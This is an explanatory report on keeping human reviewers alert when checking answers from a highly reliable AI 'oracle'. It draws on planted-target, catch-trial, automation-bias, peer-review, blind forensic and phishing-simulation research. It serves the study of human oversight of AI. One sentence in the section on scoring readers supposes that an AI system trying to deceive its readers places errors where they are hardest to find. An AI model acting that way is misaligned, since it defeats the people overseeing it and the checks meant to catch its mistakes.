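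Wolfe's 2022 study found a much longer effect. In it, 803 people, many of them medical students, used an online app that offered cash prizes to judge whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 pictures, 50% or 20% of which showed melanomas, and people received feedback on either every response or none. After a 50% block with feedback, people were more willing to report melanoma in the next block, but their ability to tell melanomas from moles barely changed. The shift toward reporting melanoma was as large in the second half of that next block as in the first, and it did not fade measurably even when a day or more passed between blocks.

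A block reliably affected the next one only if it included feedback, however many melanomas it contained. This may explain why the estimates differ. If only feedback teaches people how common targets are, ordinary work without feedback would do little to undo what they learned in a burst. But Wolfe followed people for only 80 pictures after each block, and melanomas were never rarer than one in five, so the study can't show how well a shift would last over hundreds of items with almost no targets.

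The shorter estimate may be less of a problem for an office than for an airport. Thirty bags pass through an X-ray machine in minutes, but a reader who receives two answers a day would take three weeks to see 30. If the effect fades with the number of items rather than with time, an occasional burst could be enough for that reader, while a verifier who checks all 40 of the day's answers would need one almost daily. Nobody seems to have tested items spread out like this.

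Feedback can also make people more reluctant to report targets, as it did with Wolfe's participants after a block in which 20% of cases were melanoma. Wolfe's explanation is that when targets are uncommon, most mistakes are false alarms, so most corrections are for flagging too much.

The same could happen in the office. With 299 planted errors a year, the more realistic reader from the earlier calculation would miss about 120 of them and wrongly flag about 400 correct answers. If the office told the reader about every mistake, the reader would hear about false alarms more than three times as often as misses, and might start to flag less. The 2007 experiment avoided this by giving feedback only in the bursts, where targets were common. Similarly, an office could have someone else investigate flags on real answers and not tell the reader about each false alarm, but the reader would then never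 learn which suspicions were mistaken.

### Catch trials compared with double reading

Chen and Howe wanted something more lasting than a burst, so they kept targets common throughout. In the breast screening service they had in mind, in Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. They proposed using one initial reader per image instead. Each reader would then have half as many real images and would spend the time saved on catch trials, which would always contain a target. They hoped to test this in the laboratory and then run a large clinical trial.

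In both of Chen and Howe's experiments, 4% of the real images contained a target and another 4% contained a harmless lookalike. Adding about five catch trials for every seven real images raised the overall share of targets to 44%. Chen and Howe told participants about the catch trials and their purpose, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists. They gave feedback only on the catch trials and scored only the real images.

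One experiment used letters hidden in visual noise, with a rotated T as the target and an L as the lookalike. The other used faint discs that looked more like tumours, blurred at the edge if malignant and sharp if benign. Each had 34 participants, mostly students with no training in mammography, and 20 of them served only as reviewers.

Chen and Howe reported the results as odds, calculated by resampling the data many times. Odds of 19 to 1 correspond to a probability of 95%.

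| Odds that, with catch trials, | Letters | Tumour-like discs |
|---|---|---|
| people found more real targets | 9.06 to 1 | 8.94 to 1 |
| people raised more false alarms | 5.99 to 1 | over 1,000 to 1 |
| sensitivity (d′) was higher | 3.24 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |
| the criterion (c) was lower | 11.36 to 1 | 11.36 to 1 |

The evidence that catch trials helped people find more targets is fairly weak, at about 90% in each experiment. For the tumour-like discs, the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and the evidence that catch trials caused an increase is overwhelming. Chen and Howe judged this increase too large for cancer screening and advised against a clinical trial.

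In the office, a similar rise from about 7% to 20% would mean about 1,300 more false alarms a year. The oracle makes only ten errors a year, so even if readers went from catching none to catching all ten, there would be 130 extra false alarms for each error caught.

The method of review probably didn't cause the rise. In double reading, an image counted as positive if two out of three people flagged it. In the catch-trial method, it counted if the single reader flagged it and at least one of two reviewers agreed. Suppose each person independently has the same chance, p, of flagging an image. The chance that it counts as positive is then

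double reading: 3p² − 2p³

catch trials: 2p² − p³

If p is 20%, these come to 10.4% and 7.2%, so the catch-trial method was somewhat stricter, yet false alarms still rose. This suggests that the readers themselves had become much more willing to flag images, although the calculation is based on independent reviewers, and real reviewers know that somebody has already flagged the image.

The comparison with double reading also makes the result less discouraging than it first appears. One reader with catch trials had about the same sensitivity as two readers without them, while looking at no more images. Chen and Howe acknowledge that the method would be effective if the aim were only to replace double reading without losing hits. But they did not test one reader without catch trials, so they couldn't measure how much the catch trials added. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much planted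 errors would help an office with one reader per answer, which has no second reader to replace.

An office would also struggle to reach the same error rate. Raising the share of errors among its live answers to 44% would require about 7,840 planted errors a year. At half an hour each, one person would need about two years to write them. Airports plant targets in 1–4% of bags, and none of these experiments shows that such a low rate has a similar effect.

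### Why do the studies disagree about sensitivity?

Bursts raised the sensitivity of cytologists and airport screeners, but not of the people who searched luggage in the 2007 study. Chen and Howe suggest that planted targets can only restore sensitivity lost because targets are rare. Rarity had lowered sensitivity for the images in the two studies of professionals, but not in the 2007 study. If the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues is right that rarity doesn't reliably reduce sensitivity, planted targets would have little sensitivity to restore in many tasks.

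This explanation did not predict Chen and Howe's own results. Radiologists seem to lose some sensitivity when cancers are rare, so Chen and Howe expected catch trials to help, but the trials did not help with the tumour-like discs. The explanation could still be correct, because nobody had checked whether rarity lowers sensitivity for those discs.

How thoroughly people search may also matter. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Being readier to raise the alarm doesn't help someone recognise a weapon they never look at. In Chen and Howe's letter experiment, people with catch trials took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, compared with 13.5 seconds without them, and there was weak evidence that their sensitivity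 rose. In the disc experiment, neither the time (14.9 seconds compared with 15.2) nor sensitivity changed much.

Two experiments are limited evidence, and forcing people to slow down did not help in 2007. Still, the pattern suggests that planted errors are more likely to raise readers' sensitivity if they lead readers to open the source document.

Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. A participant who searches 1,000 images at 2% prevalence sees only 20 targets, and finding 15 of them instead of 14 raises d′ by 0.15. The formula for d′ also assumes that targets vary as much as harmless items do. Suppose wrong answers vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.67 compared with 1 for correct answers. A reader who becomes readier to flag answers might go from a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 2.3% to 73% and 16%. The calculated d′ would fall from 2.0 to 1.6, although the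 reader's ability had not changed. This error could hide a real gain in sensitivity, but it probably didn't in Chen and Howe's experiments, because they found the same pattern with measures that don't rely on the usual bell curves.

### When is it enough to make people readier to flag?

A lower criterion is worth having if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. In writing about screening, Wolfe argued that fewer false alarms do not easily make up for missing more cancers, while Chen and Howe thought that no screening service could tolerate a false alarm rate of 20%.

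The ideal criterion depends on the ratio between the two costs. Let k be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The earlier calculation for the ideal observer assumed that k was 1. For other values,

c = [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln k] / d′

where p is again the share of errors. With the office's real error rate of 0.1% and a d′ of 2, the ideal criterion is 2.30 if a miss is 10 times as costly as a false alarm, 1 if it is 135 times as costly, and 0 if it is about 1,000 times as costly. A reader at c = 1 is therefore too reluctant to flag only if a missed error costs more than 135 false alarms. If a false alarm takes five minutes to clear up, that is about 11 hours of work.

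Planting errors also creates work. In the earlier calculation, 299 planted errors a year led the more realistic reader to catch about one more real error and raise about 170 more false alarms. Clearing up those false alarms would take 14 hours, and writing the planted errors would take about 150. If the scheme changed only the reader's criterion, it would therefore save time only if an escaped error created more than about 164 hours of work. A mistake in a patient's treatment or a large contract could easily be that serious, but most wrong answers in an office would not be.

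Explicit instructions may be a simpler way to get the same shift. Wolfe notes that earlier studies moved people's criterion by giving them such instructions beforehand. An office that only wants its readers to flag more answers could start by asking them to, then check whether they still do a month later.

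## Does seeing an automated aid fail keep its users checking?

People often follow a machine's mistakes even after being warned that it can be wrong. In three laboratory experiments, researchers trained people to use an automated aid, told them that it could fail and urged them to check its advice. Of the people who had never seen it give a wrong diagnosis, between a fifth and three quarters accepted the first wrong one. People who had already seen it give a wrong diagnosis checked more and accepted fewer wrong ones, but seeing one kind of failure did little to protect them from another.

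Supervising this kind of aid is closer to reading an AI system's answers than searching X-rays is, because the aid supplies an answer and a person decides whether to rely on it. There are still large differences, since most of the participants were students who watched simulated machinery for a few hours, and they could find the readings that would expose a wrong diagnosis in a few clicks.

### The first wrong diagnosis

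The three experiments used versions of one simulation, in which a person supervises a spacecraft's life-support system. When something breaks, an alarm goes off and the aid names the fault. The person can order the matching repair straight away or first check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, which each show a reading for ten seconds. Most faults take two to four readings to confirm, so the researchers could log which of the necessary checks each person skipped.

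Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, first tested 56 engineering students. Fourteen worked without an aid. The other 42 used one for two hours, during which it diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed one. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly.

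The aid therefore made students much worse at diagnosing the one fault it got wrong, but it still helped overall. Students with an aid correctly diagnosed nearly all of the other 18 faults, while students without one diagnosed about 91% of them. Across all 19 faults, students averaged about 18.6 correct diagnoses with an aid and 17.3 without one.

Among students whose aid only named the fault, 43% followed the wrong diagnosis. The share was 50% when the aid also listed what to do, and 36% when it carried out the whole repair once they approved. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but there is no sign here that people are less likely to follow a wrong answer when the system leaves the acting to them.

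While the aid was right, these students made 93.5% of the necessary checks. They made 97.6% of them for faults that needed two readings, but 91.1% for faults that also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Searching a source document for five minutes takes much more effort than either, so office readers would probably skip many more checks.

### A failure during training

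An earlier experiment with 24 people tested whether practice with a faulty aid helps. During practice, the aid gave some trainees wrong diagnoses, while the rest were only told that it could be wrong. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that the first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Five of the 24 participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is too few to show whether the training also reduced this error, which matters because extra checking helps little if people still accept wrong answers.

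Manzey's team then ran a larger experiment with 88 students. Every session ended with a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Half the students had also received one at the start, and in between the aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
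| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Among the students who received 20 correct diagnoses, those who had experienced an early failure made 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for the others. So the failure affected both checking and errors, but the evidence on errors is weaker, because 11 errors would split at least this unevenly between the two halves about one time in 20 if an early failure made no difference.

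A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow the wrong one. Among those who had seen no early failure, slightly fewer followed it after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, though the difference could easily be chance. Two hours may be too short for students to learn to over-trust a reliable aid. With the same type of aid and a similar run of correct diagnoses, 36% of students followed the wrong one in the first experiment but 14% did in the second, perhaps because the second group had an extra day of practice.

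An office could copy this training without taking much staff time. If it collected five of the oracle's real mistakes and asked each of its 20 readers to check those answers, at five minutes per answer, the exercise would take about eight hours in total, compared with about 150 hours to write 299 planted errors.

Another advantage of real mistakes is that the students had every reason to think the aid itself had failed. A reader who finds a planted error, and then learns that a colleague wrote it, learns nothing about the oracle from finding it. But an office can only collect the mistakes that somebody noticed, so a training set made from them would leave out the errors that everybody misses.

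### Looking without seeing

Many of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked it. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong, and in the second, 5 of the 11 had.

Manzey and colleagues found that students who caught the mistake spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

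In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what the readings had shown. Of the five who had checked everything and still followed the aid, four could not recall the readings correctly. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, but it had been much lower. Only one of the five knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

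Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at. Some of the students may instead have read the gauge correctly and then remembered what the diagnosis led them to expect. The timing makes inattention more likely, since a student who noticed the contradiction would probably have slowed down.

An office that treated logged clicks on sources as proof of checking would have rated these students as thorough. Requiring readers to copy the relevant figure from the source would be better. Bainbridge doubted that people notice the numbers they write down, but software could compare the copied figure with the one in the oracle's answer and flag a mismatch even if the reader missed it.

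### Does the lesson cover other kinds of failure?

The aid in these experiments can fail by giving a wrong diagnosis or by missing a fault and raising no alarm. Bahner and colleagues tested whether people who have seen it miss a fault become warier of its diagnoses.

Twenty-four engineering students trained with the aid, and one was later excluded for not following instructions. Half the students saw the aid miss two of the ten faults in training. The rest saw it catch all ten and were only warned that it could fail. In the later test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

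| | Misses during training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

The training worked very well against missed faults. But by the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned did about as well as the others, so they seem to have learned the same thing from a single failure during real work.

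None of this made them more careful with diagnoses. Both groups opened only about 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. Similarly, in the experiment with 24 trainees described above, people who had met wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

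In 2016 another team trained 45 people on a similar simulation and tested them a week later. People who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did. However, Bahner and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread from one function of a system to another.

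An oracle can also make both kinds of mistake. It can state a wrong deadline, or omit one of the contract's five deadlines. A reader who has learned to look for missing items may still accept a wrong date. Similarly, in the experiments on planted targets, planting water bottles often did not help people find a rare gun. An office would therefore do better to include both kinds of mistake in its training than to repeat one kind many times.

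Some airports now face a version of this problem because they use software that highlights knives and guns in X-ray images. CASRA, a Swiss research organisation that works on airport security, has described an eye-tracking experiment designed to test whether screeners do worse when this software misses a threat, and whether they concentrate less than they would without it. CASRA had not yet analysed the data when it described the experiment.

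### How quickly does trust come back?

In the experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues also had students rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Among students who had no early failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell slightly below its starting level after the wrong diagnosis at the end. Among students who had an early failure, trust dropped sharply at once and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. It never reached the other group's level.

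Students who had seen the aid fail early kept making nearly all the necessary checks to the end of the session, even as their trust in it recovered. This suggests that checking had become a habit that no longer depended on distrust, which is encouraging because we don't want readers to stay suspicious of a system that is right 999 times in 1,000.

It is much less clear that the habit would last long enough to matter in an office. If 20 readers share 10,000 answers a year, each reads two every working day, or 20 in two weeks. But each would see a real error only about once in 1,000 answers, or once every two years. The habit would have to last through a run of correct answers 50 times as long as the one in the experiment.

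The week between training and test in the 2016 experiment is the longest gap in any of these training studies. By the end of the three-hour test, the kind of training people had received no longer affected their trust. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work and that a laboratory has to compress them into hours. An office that tried this kind of training would probably need to repeat it, and would have to find out for itself how often.

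### Do failures make people reject good advice?

Someone who loses trust in a good system may start to ignore it. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes how people commonly neglect automation that raises false alarms. These false alarms often occur because whoever set the alarm's sensitivity didn't consider how rare the danger was.

An office could easily create this problem by adding software that marks suspicious answers. Suppose the software were as good as the best of the three hypothetical readers described earlier, catching 84% of errors and wrongly marking 2.3% of correct answers. Only about 8 of its 235 warnings a year would be right, and readers would soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

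It is less clear whether a wrong answer has the same effect as a false alarm. In the experiment with 88 students, those who saw the aid fail early checked more but did not take reliably longer to order a repair, so they apparently didn't diagnose every fault from scratch. However, the researchers did not count how often students rejected a right diagnosis, only how often they followed a wrong one.

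Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective human oversight by how far it reduces harm. In the most demanding form of effective oversight, people correct the AI's mistakes and also trust it when it works well, so that together they do better than either would alone. They add that researchers do not yet understand under what conditions oversight of AI is effective.

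A small rise in wrongly rejected answers could cancel much of the benefit. Suppose the office's readers improved as much as the students did, from accepting 20.4% of wrong answers to 4.5%. They would catch about 1.6 more of the ten real errors each year. If the training also led them to reject 1% of correct answers, and replacing each rejected answer took half an hour, they would lose 50 hours a year, or about 31 hours for each extra error caught.

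### Varying the automation and handing the task back

In older flight-simulator experiments, researchers tried to keep people alert by changing how the automation behaved during the work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and catch any malfunction that an automated monitoring system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

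After about 20 minutes, people using automation whose reliability stayed constant detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. For some people in the constant group, reliability was always low, so steady performance, as well as a good record, may lead people to check less. Someone who sees a system's performance change has a reason to keep reassessing it.

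An office could vary the number of planted errors without making its oracle less reliable. It could plant 12 in some weeks and none in others instead of six every week, which would take no extra work. Readers should not be able to tell which weeks have planted errors, because real errors will turn up in the other weeks too. It is a guess that weekly changes would work like ten-minute ones.

When people had nothing to do except monitor, the difference between constant and variable automation disappeared, and they caught failures very efficiently in both cases. This suggests that a verifier whose only job is to check answers needs such measures less than a reader who is also doing other tasks, at least for the first half hour or so, before attention begins to fade.

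*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), reports an experiment with a different approach. People did similar work for three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, every group was poor at noticing the automation's failures. In the middle of the second session, some people took over the monitoring for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they noticed significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

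Shorter periods of manual control may not have the same lasting effect. In a 2007 dissertation, *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Jones had people repeatedly take over for five minutes. They detected more malfunctions while they had control, but not after the automation resumed. The study had only nine people in each condition, so it could have missed a modest effect.

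Avril, Cegarra and colleagues recorded where people looked while working for 90 minutes with automation at different levels of reliability. When the automation was perfect and people never took over from it, they looked at it less and less, and the more they trusted it, the less they looked. Planned periods of manual control greatly reduced this decline. But keeping people's eyes on a display doesn't guarantee that they will notice what is wrong with it, as the students who looked without seeing show.

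For a reader, taking over would mean working out some answers without the oracle, which might also preserve the skills that Bainbridge expected people to lose. In the first spacecraft experiment, the 42 students given an aid diagnosed faults by hand faster after two hours of using it than before. They also got better at controlling the oxygen supply by hand, except for those whose aid had also carried out the repairs.

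The main objection is the time this takes. Ten minutes of manual work in every 90 is equivalent to working out about one answer in nine by hand, or 1,111 a year. If each takes half an hour, that is about 556 hours a year, two thirds of the time needed to spend five minutes checking every one of the oracle's answers.

In one group of the 1996 experiment, people were handed the task back only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard, and this also improved detection. An office could reserve manual work for readers who have stopped checking, but it would need a reliable way to identify them.

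## What does a reader's score on planted errors show?

The obvious way to find readers who have stopped checking is to score each reader on the share of planted errors they catch. After a hundred or more planted errors, the score shows fairly well how a reader compares with colleagues. It is a poorer guide to how many of the oracle's real mistakes the reader catches, because planted errors may be easier to find. Most of the evidence on both points comes from airports, which have scored screeners on planted images for over twenty years.

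### How many planted errors does a fair score need?

A reader who catches 24 of 30 planted errors scores 80%, but with only 30 items, luck affects the score a lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%, so the reader could be mediocre or excellent.

In the office's scheme, 20 readers share 299 planted errors a year, or about 15 each. Even if every reader had the same 80% chance of catching each error, there would be a 72% chance that at least one reader scored 60% or less. An employer who retrained everyone with such a low score would probably retrain someone who had only been unlucky.

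Buser and colleagues used their airport data, which ran from July 2015 to June 2019, to measure how quickly luck averages out. They treated each screener's score, X, as a true score, T, plus a random error, e. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people:

X = T + e

reliability = var(T) / [var(T) + var(e)]

At a reliability of 0.7, 70% of the variation in hit rates reflects real differences between screeners and 30% is due to chance. To estimate reliability, Buser and colleagues randomly split each screener's planted images into two halves and measured how closely the two hit rates agreed across all the screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times.

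A longer test is more reliable. If a test has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test k times as long:

new reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The formula fitted the airport's data closely, so Buser and colleagues used it to work out how many planted images each screener would need to see in six months.

| Reliability | Suitable for | Images needed, first half-year | Images needed, last half-year |
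|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about one person, at a minimum | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Decisions about one person, ideally | 357 | 728 |

In the last half-year, 82% of the screeners saw too few planted images to reach 0.8, and none saw enough to reach 0.9.

If the office's readers differ from each other as much as the screeners did in the first half-year, scores based on 15 planted errors each would have a reliability of about 0.27, so nearly three quarters of the variation in them would be due to chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 for all 20 readers would take almost 3,200 planted errors a year, about one for every three real answers. A single score for the whole group would be much more precise. If the readers caught 80% of all 299 planted errors, the 95% interval would be 75% to 84%.

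The number of images needed doubled over the four years because the screeners' average hit rate rose, passing 90% after about two and a half years. When almost all screeners catch almost all the planted images, their scores are close together and the small differences between them are mostly luck. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) had already reported this problem among 333 cabin baggage screeners who found the planted images easy. The correlation between their scores on odd and even days was only 0.33 after seven months. For 74 hold baggage screeners with harder images, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16 months.

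Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. This spreads the scores out again but makes them harder to compare over time, since a score can fall just because the test got harder. An office that wanted to track its readers over several years could write a large set of errors at the start, divide it at random into yearly batches and keep the later batches secret.

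The screeners' hit rate may have risen because they became more skilled or because they came to recognise the images. A screener who saw the average of 345 planted images every half-year would have seen about 2,760 in four years. The airport's two libraries held about 2,000 images in total, so each image would have come up only once or twice on average, and screeners are unlikely to have memorised them. But each weapon appeared in four images, from different angles, so the weapons could have become familiar.

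### Do people with high scores catch more real threats?

Real bombs are too rare to test whether planted-image scores predict how well screeners find real threats, so airports use covert tests, in which someone is instructed to sneak a real prohibited item past the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on planted images with the results of 1,184 covert tests. Screeners found the item in 79% of the tests. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's planted-image score, the odds of finding the item were about 1.5 times as high.

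If an average screener would pass a test 79% of the time, those odds imply a pass rate of about 85% for a screener one standard deviation above average and 72% for one that far below. So the score modestly predicts performance with real objects. Earlier, in 2017, Mitroff and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of test in one set of data and none in another.

Screeners also caught a larger share of planted images than of covert-test items. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on planted images to find 90% of real threats.

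One possible reason is that the planted images look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* found a visible artifact or an unrealistic scenario in about a third of them, although screeners rated only 14% as artificial overall. If screeners were spotting artifacts instead of weapons, a high score would be little evidence that they can find real weapons.

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested whether visible flaws in planted images make weapons easier to find. They had 83 screeners search images from one airport's system, with and without planted weapons. Weapons at an odd angle to the objects around them were easier to find, but such images were uncommon, so removing the flaw would lower the airport's hit rate only from 88.3% to 87.2%. Weapons that seemed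 to pass through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to find the weapon before noticing what is wrong with it.

The contents of the bag mattered much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of uncluttered baggage, the hit rate fell by about 10 percentage points. The software picks bags at random, but a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered one.

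An office could make the same mistake even if its editing were flawless. If the organisers pick answers at random, many planted errors will be in short answers to easy questions, where a wrong date stands out. The oracle's real mistakes are more likely to be in long answers to hard questions, and a system trying to deceive its readers could put errors where they are hardest to find. The organisers should therefore plant most of their errors in the kinds of answer where they expect the oracle to fail.

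### Estimating how many errors everyone missed

Software testers sometimes plant known bugs in a program to estimate how many real ones remain. This is called error seeding, and it uses a simple formula:

estimated real errors = real errors found / share of planted errors found

Suppose the reader who caught 24 of 30 planted errors, or 80%, also found 8 real ones in the same answers. The estimated total is 8 / 0.8 = 10 real errors, so the reader probably missed two.

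That is only right if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the reader catches only half of the real errors, the total is 8 / 0.5 = 16, and the reader missed eight. The reader's score on planted errors would be 80% in both cases, so the office can't use it to decide which estimate is right.

Luck adds further uncertainty. The confidence interval for the reader's score, 63% to 90%, turns the estimate of 10 into a range of about 9 to 13. The number of real errors found also varies by chance. A reader with an 80% chance of catching each of ten real errors will usually find between six and ten. More data would reduce both uncertainties, but the estimate would still be too low if the planted errors were easier to catch than the real ones.

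The office could partly measure the difference in difficulty by planting some of the oracle's own past mistakes alongside the invented ones. If readers caught 80% of the invented errors but 60% of the past mistakes, the better estimate would be 8 / 0.6, or about 13. Even that may be too low, since the office knows about only the past mistakes that somebody noticed. If planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, as they seem to be at airports, the formula gives a minimum.

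### Planted errors in scientific manuscripts

Medical journals have tried planting errors in text. Researchers put mistakes into a manuscript, send it to the journal's usual reviewers, and count how many the reviewers report.

In 1998, Godlee et al. added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who sent in reports mentioned an average of two. In the same year, Baxt and colleagues reported that reviewers for an emergency medicine journal missed two thirds of the major errors in an invented manuscript.

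*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the first, second and third papers, or about 29%, 30% and 33%. Some reviewers had training after the first paper, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it had only a small effect. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, reviewed ten studies and similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' detection of errors.

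These scores from the journal trials are far below those of airport screeners, and they show that experts reading text in their own field can miss most of the serious errors in it. The office's readers may not miss 70% of the oracle's errors, though. A manuscript is much longer than most answers, and reviewers have to divide their attention among several mistakes. Reviewers also decide what to put in a report, so some may have noticed errors that they didn't mention. This is less likely with the office's readers, who would have to accept or flag every answer.

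An average score can also hide differences between errors and between readers. The *BMJ* reviewers found biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Schroter and colleagues say that editors should not expect reviewers to find errors about the context of a study in particular.

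An office could report a separate score for each kind of error, such as wrong figures or missing exceptions, but each score would be less precise. If it divided its 299 planted errors among five kinds, it would have about 60 of each. A score of 80% on one kind would have an interval of 68% to 88%, even if the office pooled all the readers' results.

In the 1998 trial, Godlee et al. also tested whether accountability helps by asking some reviewers to sign their reports and others to leave them unsigned. They found no reliable difference in the number of weaknesses the two groups noticed. Requiring an office's readers to sign each check may therefore not help them find more errors.

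### Do people work differently when they know it is a test?

One group in the 1998 trial did not know it was part of a study, and Godlee et al. found no reliable difference between the groups either. Awareness of being tested is a bigger concern in forensic laboratories, where analysts regularly take proficiency tests that look nothing like ordinary casework and so recognise them as tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman et al., 2019) reports that in a 1977 national study, laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on samples disguised as routine work than on declared tests.

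Studies of firearms examiners report low error rates, but critics object that the examiners volunteered to take part and so may not be typical (Undark, 2026).

The Houston Forensic Science Center has tried to avoid both problems since 2015 by hiding mock samples among its real cases. A separate quality division invents the people and offences, copies the police's packaging and sends the evidence in through the police property room. Staff members' fingerprints are in the local database under false names, and several police officers let the division submit requests under their real names. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that a laboratory can only do this if case managers handle communication between the analysts and the people who request tests, because an analyst could otherwise phone the officer and find out that the case is fake.

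By the end of 2018 the laboratory had completed 901 of these samples, all satisfactorily. At 95% confidence, that record is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about one in 300.

Analysts recognised 51 of the samples as tests. Sometimes the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, or the fingerprints were too good. One examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. The quality staff responded by writing more messily, sometimes with the wrong hand, and by using drugs and guns that the police had been about to destroy.

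The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. Hundl and colleagues say analysts' explanations helped improve the samples, but the reward also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. An office could ask readers which answers looked planted, but it should wait until they have accepted or flagged each one. Otherwise readers might look for signs of a test instead of checking whether the answer is true.

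The firearms results show that examiners can get a perfect score while leaving many comparisons undecided. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 mock cases in which examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But of the 529 comparisons where either a match or an exclusion was correct, examiners called 225 inconclusive. They did so for 31% of the pairs from the same gun and 74% of the pairs from different guns.

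The laboratory counts an inconclusive result as satisfactory if the evidence is too poor to support a firmer one, and it had deliberately made some of the evidence difficult. But in an office, a reader who marked every hard answer "unsure" would never accept a planted error and would be of little use. The organisers need to decide in advance how to count "unsure" and report how often each reader says it. They should also say whose work the score describes. In Houston, two examiners had to agree on each firearms conclusion, so the results describe the laboratory's procedure better than any one examiner's skill.

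Testing the procedure has been useful in itself. In one mock drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, so the laboratory added a third check. The tests also revealed mistakes by the people who ran them. One analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine. The quality staff had contaminated the sample.

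Hundl and colleagues estimate that running such a programme takes at least two full-time staff. It also requires care. In April 2025 the Texas Forensic Science Commission considered the Houston laboratory's report that it had accidentally uploaded two mock DNA profiles to CODIS, the database US police use to match DNA from crimes.

### Simulated phishing emails

Many employers already plant harmless imitations of phishing emails among their staff's real messages and record who clicks. Phishing emails are designed to trick people into giving away passwords or opening dangerous links. An employee who clicks on an imitation has done much the same as a reader who accepts a planted error.

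*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* describes ten simulated phishing campaigns run over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of a large US healthcare organisation. The results depended heavily on the email. HR Dive reports that 1.8% of employees clicked a link to update their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked a link to a supposed change in the vacation policy. An employer who used only one of these emails would conclude that either 98% or 69% of staff were vigilant, depending on which email it used.

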